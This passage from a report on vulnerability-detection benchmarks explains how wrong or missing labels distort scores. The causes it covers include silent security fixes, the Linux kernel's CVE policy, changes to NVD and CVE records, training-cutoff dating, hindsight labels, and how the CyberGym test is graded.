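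Rules are easy to apply and work well on formatting changes, exact copies and conflicting labels, but they can also make a dataset look better than it is. In D2A, 47% of entries had an identical copy with the opposite label, and LineVul trained on the dataset found no flaws. After Croft and colleagues removed the conflicting "safe" entries, its recall rose to 60%. The dataset still contained other copies, however, and removing those too cut recall to 5%.

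Stricter rules also discard a lot of data. PrimeVul kept 6,968 flawed functions, although DiverseVul, one of its four sources, had 18,945. The rules favor flaws that maintainers could fix in one function and flaws with detailed descriptions. These may be easier or harder to detect than the rest, so a score on PrimeVul may not apply to flaws whose fixes change many functions.

Language models can judge commits that simple rules would throw away. *CleanVul* (2024) has a model rate each change from 0 to 4 for how likely it is to fix a flaw, then filters out changes such as test updates and reorganized code, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025). Another dataset, ReposVul, combines a language model's judgment with static analysis tools.

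This takes much less human time than reading every commit, but the model can make mistakes, as the judging model did in Nong and colleagues' audit of CWE codes. A detector built on a similar model may make the same mistakes, which the test would then score as correct.

Careful manual review gives the most accurate labels. Ding and colleagues found that 94% of the "vulnerable" labels they sampled from SVEN, a hand-checked dataset, were correct. SVEN's builders checked individual functions, whereas Devign's had people check only the commits and then labelled every edited function as vulnerable. But SVEN has only 1,606 functions and covers nine types of vulnerability.

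Neither method supplies the missing callers. Risse and colleagues suggest giving detectors the whole code base, which test builders can recover from the commit identifiers. Even then, a classifier could score well by counting words. SEC-bench, a test of AI agents, relies on running the programs instead.

The two reviewers in the study by Risse and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions, or about half an hour each. They initially agreed on whether a function was flawed in 82% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. At that pace, checking the 11,823 functions labeled flawed in Big-Vul would take about 5,900 hours, roughly three years of full-time work for one person. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen functions is enough to estimate the error rate, but it leaves the errors in the remaining labels uncorrected.

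## Security fixes that were never announced

The hand checks described so far mostly covered functions labeled "flawed". The label "safe" can also be wrong, because test builders usually give it to any code not recorded as flawed. Some of these errors come from silent fixes, in which developers repair a security flaw and publish the repair without saying that it concerns security.

### Why developers keep quiet

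Some developers follow a rule not to mention security in commit messages. The Apache Software Foundation sets this rule for the teams behind its open-source projects in *ASF Project Security for Committers*. A team commits the fix, publishes a release that contains it, and announces the flaw with the release or afterward. This gives attackers less time to work out the flaw before users can install the fix. In separate guidance, the foundation warns that outsiders may still recognize a security fix once it is public, and advises teams to plan the next release without much delay.

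The messages on many of these commits still don't mention the vulnerability after it is announced. Apache teams that use Subversion, an older system for storing code, add the CVE number to the commit's log entry later. Changing a published commit in Git causes problems, so Apache tells teams not to try. A dataset builder who searches commit messages for security words, as Devign's builders did, can therefore miss these fixes, however old the announcement is.

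Requesting a CVE number also takes work. In *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports*, Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025) asked open-source maintainers why flaws with CVE numbers take longer to resolve than flaws without them. Of the 49 who replied, 17 mentioned the more formal process and 16 mentioned public scrutiny or a lack of resources. The question didn't cover why some flaws never get a number, but a maintainer can avoid the formal process and the scrutiny by not requesting one. On huntr, a site that pays people to report flaws in open-source software, a report on a less popular project gets a CVE number only if the maintainer agrees.

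In other cases, nobody realizes that a bug affects security. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page explains that almost any bug in the kernel, the core of the operating system, might be exploitable, but that this is often not evident when developers fix it. *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) describes a serious kernel flaw that developers fixed in public in February 2008. For more than ten months, the flaw had no CVE number and no record of its effect on security, and few distributors shipped the fix. It got a CVE number in January 2009, after the researchers reported their findings.

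### Announced later, never announced, not yet found

Suppose a dataset builder labels every function in release 2.0 of the imaginary image library, using the CVE records available in June. Three flawed functions have no record then. The maintainers have already fixed one and will announce the flaw in September. They fixed another with the commit message "simplify length handling" and will never announce it. Nobody has noticed the flaw in the third.

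In June all three functions are labeled "safe", so a detector's report of any of them counts as a false alarm. If the builder rebuilds the dataset in October, the function whose flaw was announced in September will be labeled correctly. The function that was repaired without an announcement will stay mislabeled unless somebody reexamines the old commit and recognizes that it fixed a vulnerability. The remaining function's label can change only after somebody discovers its flaw.

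Unannounced fixes also cause label errors in other tests. If a scanner reports a silently fixed flaw in an old release and OSV has no entry for it, a test that relies on OSV counts the report as a false positive. In tests of how well a system identifies commits that fix security flaws, the silent fix is labeled as an ordinary commit.

### Why better detectors lose more points

Take a program with 1,000 functions, 20 of them flawed. CVE records cover ten of the flaws, and developers repaired the other ten silently in later releases, so the answer key calls those functions safe. Two detectors each report four functions that really are safe, but they differ in how many flaws they find:

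| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced flaws reported | 6 | 7 |
| Silently fixed flaws reported | 1 | 7 |
| Safe functions reported | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms according to the key | 5 | 11 |
| True precision | 64% | 78% |
| Measured precision | 55% | 39% |
| True recall | 35% | 70% |
| Measured recall | 60% | 70% |
| True F1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Measured F1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

B is better than A on every true measure but has a lower measured F1, because the grader counts seven of B's correct reports as false alarms and only one of A's. This could happen if A is a classifier that learned the key's mistakes from its training data and B is an AI agent that was not trained on that data.

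Missing labels lower measured precision in proportion, so the more precise of two detectors loses more percentage points, even when both find silently fixed flaws as easily as announced ones. If half the flaws were missing from the answer key, a true precision of 80% would be measured as 40%, and a true precision of 40% as 20%.

### How common are silent fixes?

The most recent estimate covers flaws that developers announced later. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 832 CVE records for Java packages in the Maven system, from 257 code repositories. They classed 361 of the fixes (43.4%) as silent, meaning that the fix contained no information about the vulnerability, such as a link to a public issue that discusses it.

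Only 51 repositories had both silent and openly described fixes, but they accounted for 59% of the CVE records. A test builder therefore can't avoid the problem by leaving out a few secretive projects.

Hasan and colleagues could establish the order of events for 332 of the silent fixes. In 82% of these cases, the repaired release came out before the NVD published the flaw. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) found that fixes for four recent flaws in gVisor, a program that isolates other software, were available for most of a year before the CVE records appeared.

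Every flaw in the Maven sample eventually got a CVE number, so the 43.4% doesn't measure how many flaws never get one. Bug-bounty reports are better evidence of that. Ayala and colleagues collected 4,033 public reports about open-source projects from huntr and a similar site, HackerOne, and 2,386 of them (59%) had no CVE number. Although these reports were public, an answer key built only from CVE records would omit the flaws they describe.

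Some of the 2,386 may not have needed a CVE record. The team read 250 of them and found that in 175 cases the maintainer gave no reason for not requesting one. In 51 cases the maintainer said that a fix was in place or that the patch made an attack impossible, but that doesn't justify leaving older releases without a record. In the other 24 the flaw posed little threat, and the team counts only these as having a valid reason. However, the lack of an explanation in the 175 cases doesn't prove that they needed a record.

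The figures are lower for security advisories. In the same study, 378 of 3,798 reviewed GitHub advisories (10%) had no CVE number. The team read 250 of those 378 and found that 78 were duplicates of another advisory, so the CVE list may still include the flaws they describe. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) found no CVE number for about a quarter of the advisories in its dataset of open-source packages. None of these counts includes flaws whose only public trace is the commit that fixed them.

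*Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (2023) repeats a higher figure from earlier work, that developers silently fix more than half of open-source flaws. This figure combines flaws that were never listed in CVE or NVD with flaws that were listed very late, so it can't be used as a rate for either group.

### What the detection tools show

Researchers have built classifiers that try to recognize silent fixes from the code change alone. These classifiers make too many mistakes for a count of their reports across many projects to be a good measure of how common silent fixes are.

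*FIXSEEKER* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that flags likely security fixes, tested on known fixes mixed with other commits. On C and C++ code with equal numbers of both, it found 90% of the fixes with a precision of 82%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 20% of the ordinary commits. At those rates, in a project with 100 security fixes and 10,000 ordinary commits, it would flag about 90 of the fixes and 2,000 of the others. On a more realistic mix of 25 ordinary commits to each fix, its F1 was 0.50. The team took that ratio from an earlier study, so it isn't an estimate of how common security fixes are.

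Results also vary greatly between tests. VulFixMiner, an older tool, found 77% of the C and C++ fixes in the balanced Fixseeker test. It found only 22% in the test in *COMMITSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which ran the existing tool on newer fixes.

The people who build these tools need examples of ordinary commits, but silent fixes can be mixed in with them. Cheng and colleagues removed commits with security-related words in their messages, because some might be undocumented security fixes and checking them all by hand was impractical. However, a security fix with a neutral message passes this filter and stays among the ordinary commits.

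Wu and colleagues used a similar filter on 11 projects. To check the result, they read a random sample of 100 of their 1,118 ordinary commits and found no security fixes. This suggests that hidden fixes are not very common among such commits, although a reviewer may overlook a flaw that the developers also failed to recognize.

The sample is also small. Finding no hidden fixes in 100 commits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In their dataset, that would be at most 34 hidden fixes, compared with 681 known ones. But the larger Fixseeker test has 25 ordinary commits for each known fix, so a rate of 1% there would mean one hidden fix for every four known ones.

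### Re-checking false alarms

A grader can correct many of these errors by having people examine each supposed false alarm. In the example with 1,000 functions, they would read at most 16 functions instead of all 990 labeled safe. If the seven silently fixed flaws that B found include the one A found, the grader would add seven flaws to the key. B's measured precision would then rise from 39% to its true value of 78%.

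Its measured recall would also rise, from 70% to 82%. That figure is too high because it leaves out the three remaining flaws, which neither detector reported. The grader also has to re-check both detectors' reports. If people re-check only B's, any additional flaw that only A found still counts as a false positive for A.

Dataset builders have rarely checked code labeled safe. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) reviewed 31 vulnerability datasets and found that 77% took their labels from the NVD. For 15 of the datasets, nobody had checked anything by hand, and no study had checked the code labeled safe for flaws.

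People who tested supposedly unaffected software have sometimes found real flaws in it. Dong and colleagues confirmed that 12 previously unlisted releases were vulnerable. If a scanner had reported those releases, any answer key built on the earlier sources would have counted all 12 reports as false alarms. The flaws in those releases were already known, but AI agents have also found previously unknown flaws while working on the CyberGym test.

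### The Linux kernel's opposite policy

Until 2024, few Linux kernel fixes received CVE numbers. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who argued that only a small fraction of the kernel's security fixes got one, and that the number came 100 days after the fix on average.

The Linux kernel project became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 13 February 2024, and it now assigns a CVE number to any fix in a supported release that might affect security. The kernel documentation calls the team that does this "overly cautious". Leemhuis reports in *Linux* that new kernel CVE records rose from between four and six a week to about 55.

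*How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024), written by a member of the team, describes the procedure. At first, three developers read every commit that entered the stable releases and voted on it. A commit with three votes got a CVE number, and one with two votes got another review and a discussion. This produced 863 numbers from 16,514 commits, or about 5%. The share of bug fixes that got a number must be higher, since the commits presumably include new features and routine work.

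Jones argues that the team can't limit itself to severe flaws because it doesn't know how people use the kernel. A flaw that nobody can reach on one system may be easy to exploit on another, and an attacker may combine several minor flaws. Jones also thinks the old practice gave users a false sense of security, because distributors who copied only the fixes with CVE numbers missed hundreds of others.

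Distributors do much of the extra work the new policy creates. SUSE, which sells a version of Linux, complains in *Understanding the Evolving Landscape of Linux Kernel CVEs* that the number of kernel records its staff must assess has grown more than tenfold, to potentially over 4,000 a year. It says that nearly every bug fix now gets a CVE number and that many may have "no significant security impact".

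The argument resumed in July 2026, when the kernel team published 432 CVE records in about 31 hours. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a post to a security mailing list, Schaumann (2026) called the batch an "onslaught". Peter Gutmann, quoted in a reply by Meissner (2026), suspected "malicious compliance" and joked that the batch might contain one security problem and 432 corrected typos in comments. Meissner, who works at SUSE, answered that such volumes were not new and that the company had automated much of its work to cope.

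Kroah-Hartman, writing as Greg KH (2026), explained that the batch came from a review backlog built up over six weeks of conferences and vacations. He recommends installing every kernel update. Users who prefer to choose can compare the files listed in each record with the files their own system uses, and normally about 10% of the records match. The other 90% can still describe real flaws, such as those in drivers for rare hardware.

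Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but doesn't help assign the numbers, replied that the team doesn't give them to typing errors and presumes that a bug is a vulnerability only when it can't be certain either way. He added that AI is becoming good at turning minor bugs into vulnerabilities, which strengthens the case for caution.

Gutmann's joke is therefore unfair, but SUSE's criticism is harder to dismiss. By June 2024 the team had withdrawn 65 CVE numbers after outsiders objected, and Jones credits SUSE's engineers with spotting many of the mistakes. The two sides mostly disagree about what a CVE number should mean. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) quote Kroah-Hartman as calling it "just a hint" that a bug fix may matter to the reader. SUSE's customers often take it as a warning of a real risk.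 Neither side gives a hand-checked estimate of how many kernel records describe bugs an attacker could use.

For test builders, the policy replaces some missing labels with doubtful ones. More flaws now have a record that identifies the fixing commit, so fewer flawed functions are labeled safe. But functions with harmless bugs are now labeled flawed, and a detector that ignores them loses recall. Such a label is wrong if the test is meant to measure how well a detector finds flaws that an attacker could exploit, but reasonable if the detector only has to find bugs that might affect security.

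Filtering by severity is difficult because the kernel team doesn't assign severity scores. Przymus and colleagues collected 6,464 kernel records issued under the new policy and found scores for only 58% of them.

The change also matters for datasets that cover both periods, especially since the kernel can dominate a dataset, as it does in Chen and colleagues' collection of 1,128 flaws. A classifier trained on kernel records from before February 2024 and tested on later ones is graded against a broader definition of "flawed" than the one it learned. Its recall could fall even if it finds the older kind of flaw as well as before.

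## Records that change after a benchmark copies them

An answer key built from CVE, NVD or OSV data is a snapshot of the records on one day. People keep editing the originals, so the snapshot differs more and more from the current records. This snapshot drift can change a detector's score even if the detector gives the same answers about the same software.

### What changes after the copy

Many changes are new records for old code. If a researcher finds a flaw in 2026 that dates from 2016, ten years of releases marked safe in an older answer key turn out to be flawed. The same happens when developers fix a flaw silently and announce it later.

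CNAs also correct version ranges. The security team of Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines, found that some of its older CVE records wrongly listed versions as fixed. thenote.app's *Reconciling the Past* lists three unfixed flaws with CVE numbers from 2020 and 2021. The team scheduled its corrections for 1 June 2026 and warned that scanners might then report issues they had previously missed. If a scanner correctly reported one of these flaws in a supposedly fixed release, a benchmark would deduct a point using the old record but award one using the corrected record.

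CVE identifiers may soon change more often. In August 2026 the CVE Program's board discussed a CNA that had grouped several flaws in one record, citing the growing number of flaws and the need for efficiency (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The September minutes list plans to make one flaw per number a firm requirement and to review known records that break it. Splitting any of those records would put older benchmark answer keys out of date.

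Rejections after publication are rare. On 7 January 2026, 1,648 of the 40,480 CVE records numbered for 2025 were marked "rejected", but only 85 had changed from published to rejected, according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Another 18 rejections followed a dispute, and nearly all the rest were for numbers that never had a published record. The count dates from a week after the year ended, so it leaves out anything that people challenged later.

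Some invalid CVE records spread before anyone objects to them. The software company JFrog examined 55 records that came from a single GitHub repository and found that 54 described nonexistent flaws generated by AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the records still reached the NVD, and that one had the maximum severity score of 10. A benchmark copied from the NVD at that point would include these fake flaws in its answer key.

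Severity scores can arrive long after the record. ITPro's *The CVE system isn’t working* cites a study of 1,552 open-source flaws disclosed in 2025, in which 64% had no severity score from the NVD. The average delay between disclosure and scoring was more than six weeks. If a test builder selects flaws rated severe soon after disclosure, the selection depends partly on which records NIST's staff scored first.

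The catalogue that defines the type codes, CWE, also changes. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced CWE 5.0 for 28 October, with changes to the data model that could break existing software. A grading script written for the old format may therefore fail on new data even when the type of flaw is the same.

Nobody has a good count of how often the important fields change. RogoLabs' *CVE Update Analysis Report* found that 94.87% of 318,228 CVE records had changed at least once, but it counted every edit to a file, including those that only changed its format. The CVE Program (2026) makes such edits in bulk, as in February 2026, when it standardized the dates in many records. The 94.87% figure therefore doesn't show how many labels in an answer key would change.

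### The same reports, scored a year later

Suppose a detector examines a large set of packages and reports 200 of them as flawed. A snapshot of the vulnerability database lists flaws in 120 of those, so the detector's measured precision is 60%. Over the next year, database staff list flaws in 30 more of the 200 packages and withdraw the entries for 10 of the original 120. A new snapshot therefore lists flaws in 140, and the measured precision of the same 200 reports rises to 70%.

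Recall can move in the opposite direction. Suppose the first snapshot listed 150 flawed packages and the detector found 120 of them, a recall of 80%. The newer snapshot adds 50 flawed packages, of which the detector had flagged 20 and called 30 safe. The detector has now found 140 of 200, so recall falls to 70%.

These changes matter most when people compare scores from different dates. Imagine that another team releases a detector a year later, tests it only on the newer snapshot and gets a precision of 67%. The new detector is less precise than the older one, which gets 70% on the same records, but it looks better when compared with the older detector's published 60%.

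The rise from 60% to 70% may not independently confirm that the detector was right, because its developers may have sent their findings to maintainers, who then requested CVE numbers. The resulting records are good evidence if the maintainers checked each finding, but not if a CNA published them with little checking. Either way, a rival detector would gain less if its developers kept equally good findings to themselves.

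### NIST's new policy

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE record. It had a backlog dating from early 2024, and CVE submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. "This is just something we can't keep up with," NIST official Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

| | Earlier policy | Policy since 15 April 2026 |
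|---|---|---|
| New records | Enrich all of them | Enrich priority groups; label the rest "Lowest Priority" |
| Backlog published before 1 March 2026 | Enrich eventually | Label it "Not Scheduled"; enrich priority records as resources allow |
| Severity | Add NIST's own score to every record | Add no routine second score where the CNA has given one |
| Records modified after enrichment | Re-analyze all of them | Re-analyze only if NIST knows of a change that materially affects its details |

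The new criteria refer to "critical software", which NIST defines separately. NIST has always prioritised flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, so the backlog contains none of them. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment, a new analysis or a separate severity score.

The greatest danger to an answer key is a missing product list that a script treats as a negative label. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 real flaws in each of two years, and NIST staff add product lists to 900 of the first year's flaws and 400 of the second's. A perfect detector reports all 1,000 flaws from each year, but the grader counts a report as correct only if the NVD links the flaw to a product. Measured precision falls from 90% to 40%, while measured recall stays at 100%. A reader might conclude that the detector had become much worse at avoiding false alarms.

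The test builder can avoid that mistake by leaving records without product lists out of the test. But then answer keys for recent flaws will contain a larger share of products that NIST considers important, and flaws in those products may be easier or harder to detect. Famous programs, for example, have had more outside scrutiny, and AI models have probably been trained on more text about them. A difference between scores on 2023 and 2026 flaws could therefore come from the change in which products are included.

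Dividing the data at 15 April 2026 doesn't solve this, because the backlog began in early 2024. Staff had enriched only some of the records from then until February 2026 and had not reached the rest. A comparison of older and newer flaws needs at least one more boundary, in early 2024, and even then the enriched records from the middle period may not be typical.

The policy on modified records also makes the current NVD a less reliable source of corrections. Suppose NIST staff gave the imaginary image library the range "before 2.1", and the CNA later corrects its own record to "from 1.4 up to, but not including, 2.1". Staff used to analyze such a record again, but now they do so only if they know that the change matters. The old range may therefore stay in the NVD's product list after the CVE record is corrected, and a test builder who downloads a new copy would still get the error. NIST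 is moving the records it deferred in 2025 to the status "Modified After Enrichment", which at least helps test builders find records whose details may be out of date.

Which flaws pass a severity filter now depends more on who assigned the score. A CNA might rate a flaw 6.8 ("medium") where NIST staff would have given it 7.2 ("high"). Under the earlier policy, a test restricted to NIST's high scores would have included the flaw. If the builder now uses the CNA's score because it is the only one, the test excludes the flaw, even though neither score is necessarily wrong.

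Other organizations fill some of the gaps. NIST's *NVD News* (2024) announced in November that the NVD would begin taking in data that authorized publishers add to CVE records, as well as data from CNAs. One such publisher is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose staff add missing severity scores, type codes and product names to records of flaws that meet certain threat criteria. These additions make the data more complete, but values in the same field may now come from organizations with different methods. An answer key should record who supplied each value and when.

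### Plans for reform

On 12 August 2026, NIST asked the public for advice on modernizing the NVD. The request had 30 questions and was open until 13 October. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST wants a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated", with AI doing some of the work. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a response by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposed four structural changes to the wider CVE system.

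Automation could leave fewer fields empty. But if NIST used a language model to choose type codes, a detector based on a similar model might make the same mistakes and be scored as correct.

CISA published a quality framework for the CVE Program on 22 September, covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Its potential measures include the share of records that meet defined quality criteria and how often records need correcting after publication (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). CISA set no targets or deadlines for these measures.

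The correction rate would help test builders because it directly measures one cause of snapshot drift. They would need a separate rate for each field, since a corrected range affects an answer key more than a corrected spelling. A low rate could mean that the records are accurate or that nobody is checking them. A CNA that wanted a good rating could also keep its rate low by ignoring requests for corrections.

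### Dating a flaw against a model's training data

Many tests include only flaws whose recorded publication date falls after the model's training cut-off, the date its training data ends. If a flaw became public well before its recorded date, it can pass this filter even though the training data describes it.

A flaw often becomes public before its CVE record is published. Suppose a model's training data ends on 30 June 2026. Maintainers fix a flaw in a public commit on 10 May, a website describes it on 20 May, and the CVE record appears on 3 July. A filter that uses the record's publication date would keep this flaw in the test, although the model may have been trained on both the fix and the description. *Cleaning the NVD* found a similar, long-standing problem with the NVD's dates, and silent fixes can precede their records by months. The CVE Program has a form for reporting CVE numbers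 that people already use in public but whose records the CNA has not yet published.

A minority of contaminated tasks can noticeably raise a score. If a model has read about 30% of the flaws in a test, and solves 80% of those and 50% of the rest, it will score 59%. A test builder who believes every flaw is new to the model will overestimate its success rate on new flaws by nine percentage points.

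The date a CVE number was created is also an unreliable guide to when a flaw became known. In 2022 news sites relied on this date when they reported that Adobe had known about a critical flaw since at least 27 January. Jericho (2022), in *CVE ID Created Date != Much of Anything*, explains that MITRE creates numbers before giving them to software makers and researchers, so the date shows only when the number was created. On a security mailing list, Steve (2012), writing for the CVE team, warned that the "assigned" date may fall after the flaw became public, and added that CVE published no dates for disclosure or patches.

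MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program's secretariat, acknowledged in November 2026 that 87% of its recent CVE records have inaccurate publication times. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that the errors come from a legacy system that MITRE plans to retire in 2027.

The 87% covers only MITRE's own records, not the whole CVE list. MITRE (2026) says it usually publishes a record when the maker of the affected product has no CNA of its own, and that such flaws tend to be in software with limited distribution. The incorrect times may therefore be concentrated in smaller projects. Their effect on a test also depends on the size and direction of the error. An error of a few hours matters only for a flaw published near the cut-off. A time that is weeks too late may cause the filter to admit a flaw that was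 public during training, while a time that is too early only removes a flaw the test could have used.

In September 2024 the CVE Program corrected wrong dates in about 27,000 records, all published before 2023. A change of format had introduced the errors. The program also warned of discrepancies in about 515 records that MITRE had published in May and June 2024. A snapshot of the CVE list from before the correction still has the wrong dates, so anyone who uses it to select flaws by date for a benchmark will repeat the errors.

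A safer filter uses the earliest date among the fixing commit, the maintainers' announcement, the pages that the record links to and the record itself. The builder can also leave a gap of some months after the cut-off. Both steps shrink the test, and the first requires finding the fixing commit, which many records don't list. Neither step can rule out an earlier discussion that no record links to.

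### Classifiers trained with hindsight

The labels used to train a classifier can also contain later knowledge. Suppose a file in a 2015 release contained a flaw that nobody found until 2018. A researcher who builds a dataset in 2019 labels the file "flawed" and trains a classifier to predict flaws in the next 2015 release. No one could have trained that classifier in 2015, because the file would have been labeled safe then.

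Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues measured how much this matters in *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (2019), using 1,898 flaws in 74 releases of the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the network tool Wireshark. They trained three existing kinds of predictor, first with all the labels known in hindsight and then with only those available at the time. The table shows the average Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), on which random guessing scores about 0.

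| Project | Labels from hindsight | Labels known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| OpenSSL | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Wireshark | 0.43 | 0.10 |

With realistic labels, the predictors lost almost all of their apparent skill on Linux. They had fewer examples of flawed code to learn from, and they learned to treat code with undiscovered flaws as safe.

Repeated files probably also explain part of the drop. A flaw often survives from one release to the next, so a predictor trained with hindsight can be trained on a file labeled "flawed" and then tested on nearly the same file. Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from What We Know*, found that only about 30% of Linux files change between releases, compared with more than 70% in the other two projects. Linux also had the highest score with hindsight and the largest drop without it. This fits the explanation, though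 three projects are too few to confirm it.

To avoid the doubtful "safe" labels, Garg and colleagues trained their system, TROVON, only on files that maintainers changed to fix a known flaw. It learns to turn the old version of each repaired function into the new one and to leave the other functions in those files unchanged. If it changes code in an unfamiliar file, it flags that file as probably flawed.

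With only the labels known at the time, TROVON had an MCC of 0.39, a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.58. Garg and colleagues report that its recall was about 15 times that of the older methods, which implies that they found only about 4% of the flawed files. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the study's introduction gives an MCC 3.63 times higher than that of the older methods, while its summary gives an improvement of 35.52% in the same setting. TROVON also treats every function edited in a fix as flawed, so it can learn from supporting and unrelated edits, and it treats the other functions in a repaired file as sound.

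Other researchers have kept the doubtful labels and tried to limit the harm they do. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) applies training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. *Today's cat is tomorrow's dog* (Paramitha, Feng and Massacci, 2025) directly addresses labels that change over time. Researchers are still studying which labels to use for predictors that assess each commit as it arrives, as in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026).

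The drop that Jimenez and colleagues found doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because people don't usually train an agent on one project's labels and then test it on that project's next release. An agent can still benefit from hindsight if its training data included later reports about the code in the test.

### Freezing the answer key or updating it

A test builder can make scores repeatable by saving a dated copy of every record the answer key uses. This is easy for CVE records because the CVE Program posts a complete copy of the list each midnight and keeps a full history of changes. If the builder states the date, anyone can recover the same records. That archive doesn't include NIST's enrichment or OSV's version ranges, which the builder has to save separately.

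Freezing a snapshot keeps its errors in the answer key. In the example with 200 packages, a frozen snapshot would indefinitely credit the detector for the ten withdrawn entries and count the 30 newly listed packages as false alarms. Croft and colleagues include "currentness", meaning that data should not be obsolete, among the qualities a vulnerability dataset needs. A frozen test also becomes less useful for new models, because more of its flaws predate their training cut-offs.

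A benchmark that uses live data picks up corrections, but its scores from different dates are hard to compare. The OSV-based scanner test by Mandl and colleagues changed by 32 entries out of 1,000 in 13 days. Live data can still contain uncorrected errors, because NIST no longer re-analyzes every modified record.

A compromise is to rank detectors on a fixed answer key, save all their reports, and score the same reports again each year against a new snapshot of the records. Publishing both results would separate changes in the records from changes in the detectors. Rescoring is easy when the test only compares reports with a list. It doesn't work when a wrong record has shaped the task, for instance by giving an AI agent a misleading description, because the agent might have acted differently with the right one. The tester then has to run every agent again, which is expensive and may be impossible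 for models that companies have withdrawn.

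## An audit of CyberGym, a test scored by running programs

CyberGym's grader runs programs instead of comparing an agent's reports with a list of known flaws, so a wrong type code or version range in the NVD can't change the score. But each task relies on an old record of which flaw the program had and which commit fixed it. In November 2026 two researchers published a check of these records for the whole test.

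### What the agent gets and how the grader scores it

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, describe 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects, most of them written in C or C++. Each task concerns one flaw that maintainers have already repaired. The agent must write a proof-of-concept input that triggers it. It can try inputs on the old program and read the output, but it never gets to run the fixed one. The test has four levels, which differ in what else the agent receives:

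| Level | Material |
|---|---|
| 0 | The source code from just before the fix |
| 1 (standard) | The same code and a short description of the flaw |
| 2 | All of that and the crash report from a known proof-of-concept input |
| 3 | All of that, the patch and the fixed source code |

The test's builders compiled both versions of each program with sanitizers, tools that add checks to stop a program with an error report when it misuses memory. An input passes the before-and-after check if only the old version stops with such a report. Wang and colleagues write that an input that passes "accurately reproduces the specific vulnerability that the patch addresses".

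The original scores were low. Claude Sonnet 4 did best among the models run without extended reasoning, passing 17.9% of the tasks at Level 1. GPT-5 with extended reasoning passed 22.0% of a sample of 300 tasks. GPT-4.1 passed about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it.

The team also checked whether models did better on flaws disclosed before their training cut-offs. It found no significant difference for any of four models, but the test was weak. GPT-4.1 passed 9.7% of the older tasks and 5.6% of the newer ones, and with only 142 newer tasks, the gap could be real or could easily have arisen by chance. The result also provides little evidence about later models, which pass most of the tasks.

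### From a crash to a finished task

CyberGym's raw data comes from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. When OSS-Fuzz finds an input that crashes a program, it reruns that input on new versions, usually once a day, and marks the flaw as fixed when the crash stops. Any commit since the last crash could be the fix. One flaw in ImageMagick had 14 candidate commits that changed 83 files, and the commit at which OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix had only updated the change log.

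Finding the exact commit requires rebuilding versions in between and running the input on each. The search halves the range each time until it reaches the earliest commit at which the program no longer crashes. Old software is hard to rebuild because the libraries it needs have changed or moved. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restores the right versions of those libraries. It reproduced 81 of 100 randomly chosen flaws, compared with 37 for the tool that OSS-Fuzz provides. The resulting collection, also called ARVO, has 6,138 flaws from 311 projects. In CyberGym, 1,368 tasks come from an earlier edition of ARVO, and the other 139 were collected for CyberGym from newer OSS-Fuzz flaws.

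GPT-4.1 then rewrote the message of each fixing commit as a description of the flaw. Each task's crash therefore comes from OSS-Fuzz, while its patch and description come from the commit that the search found. If the search found the wrong commit, the patch and description agree with each other but don't correspond to the crash.

### What a crash proves

Running the programs avoids several errors that affect tests of classifiers. A known input crashes the old version, so that version does contain a flaw, and nobody has to guess which of five edited functions was at fault. The agent has the whole program, including the callers that a single-function test leaves out. The test also depends little on CVE records, since Mei and colleagues could link only 221 of their 6,138 flaws to a CVE number.

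But a crash can come from a flaw other than the target. Suppose the old version of the imaginary image library has the target flaw in one function and an unrelated flaw in another, and an agent's input triggers the unrelated one. If the fixed version also repairs that flaw, the input crashes only the old version and passes without triggering the target flaw.

A correct input can also fail. Suppose the maintainers added the missing length check to one function but missed the same mistake in a second function. An agent reads the description and writes an input that reaches the second function. The program crashes both before and after the patch, so the agent gets no credit.

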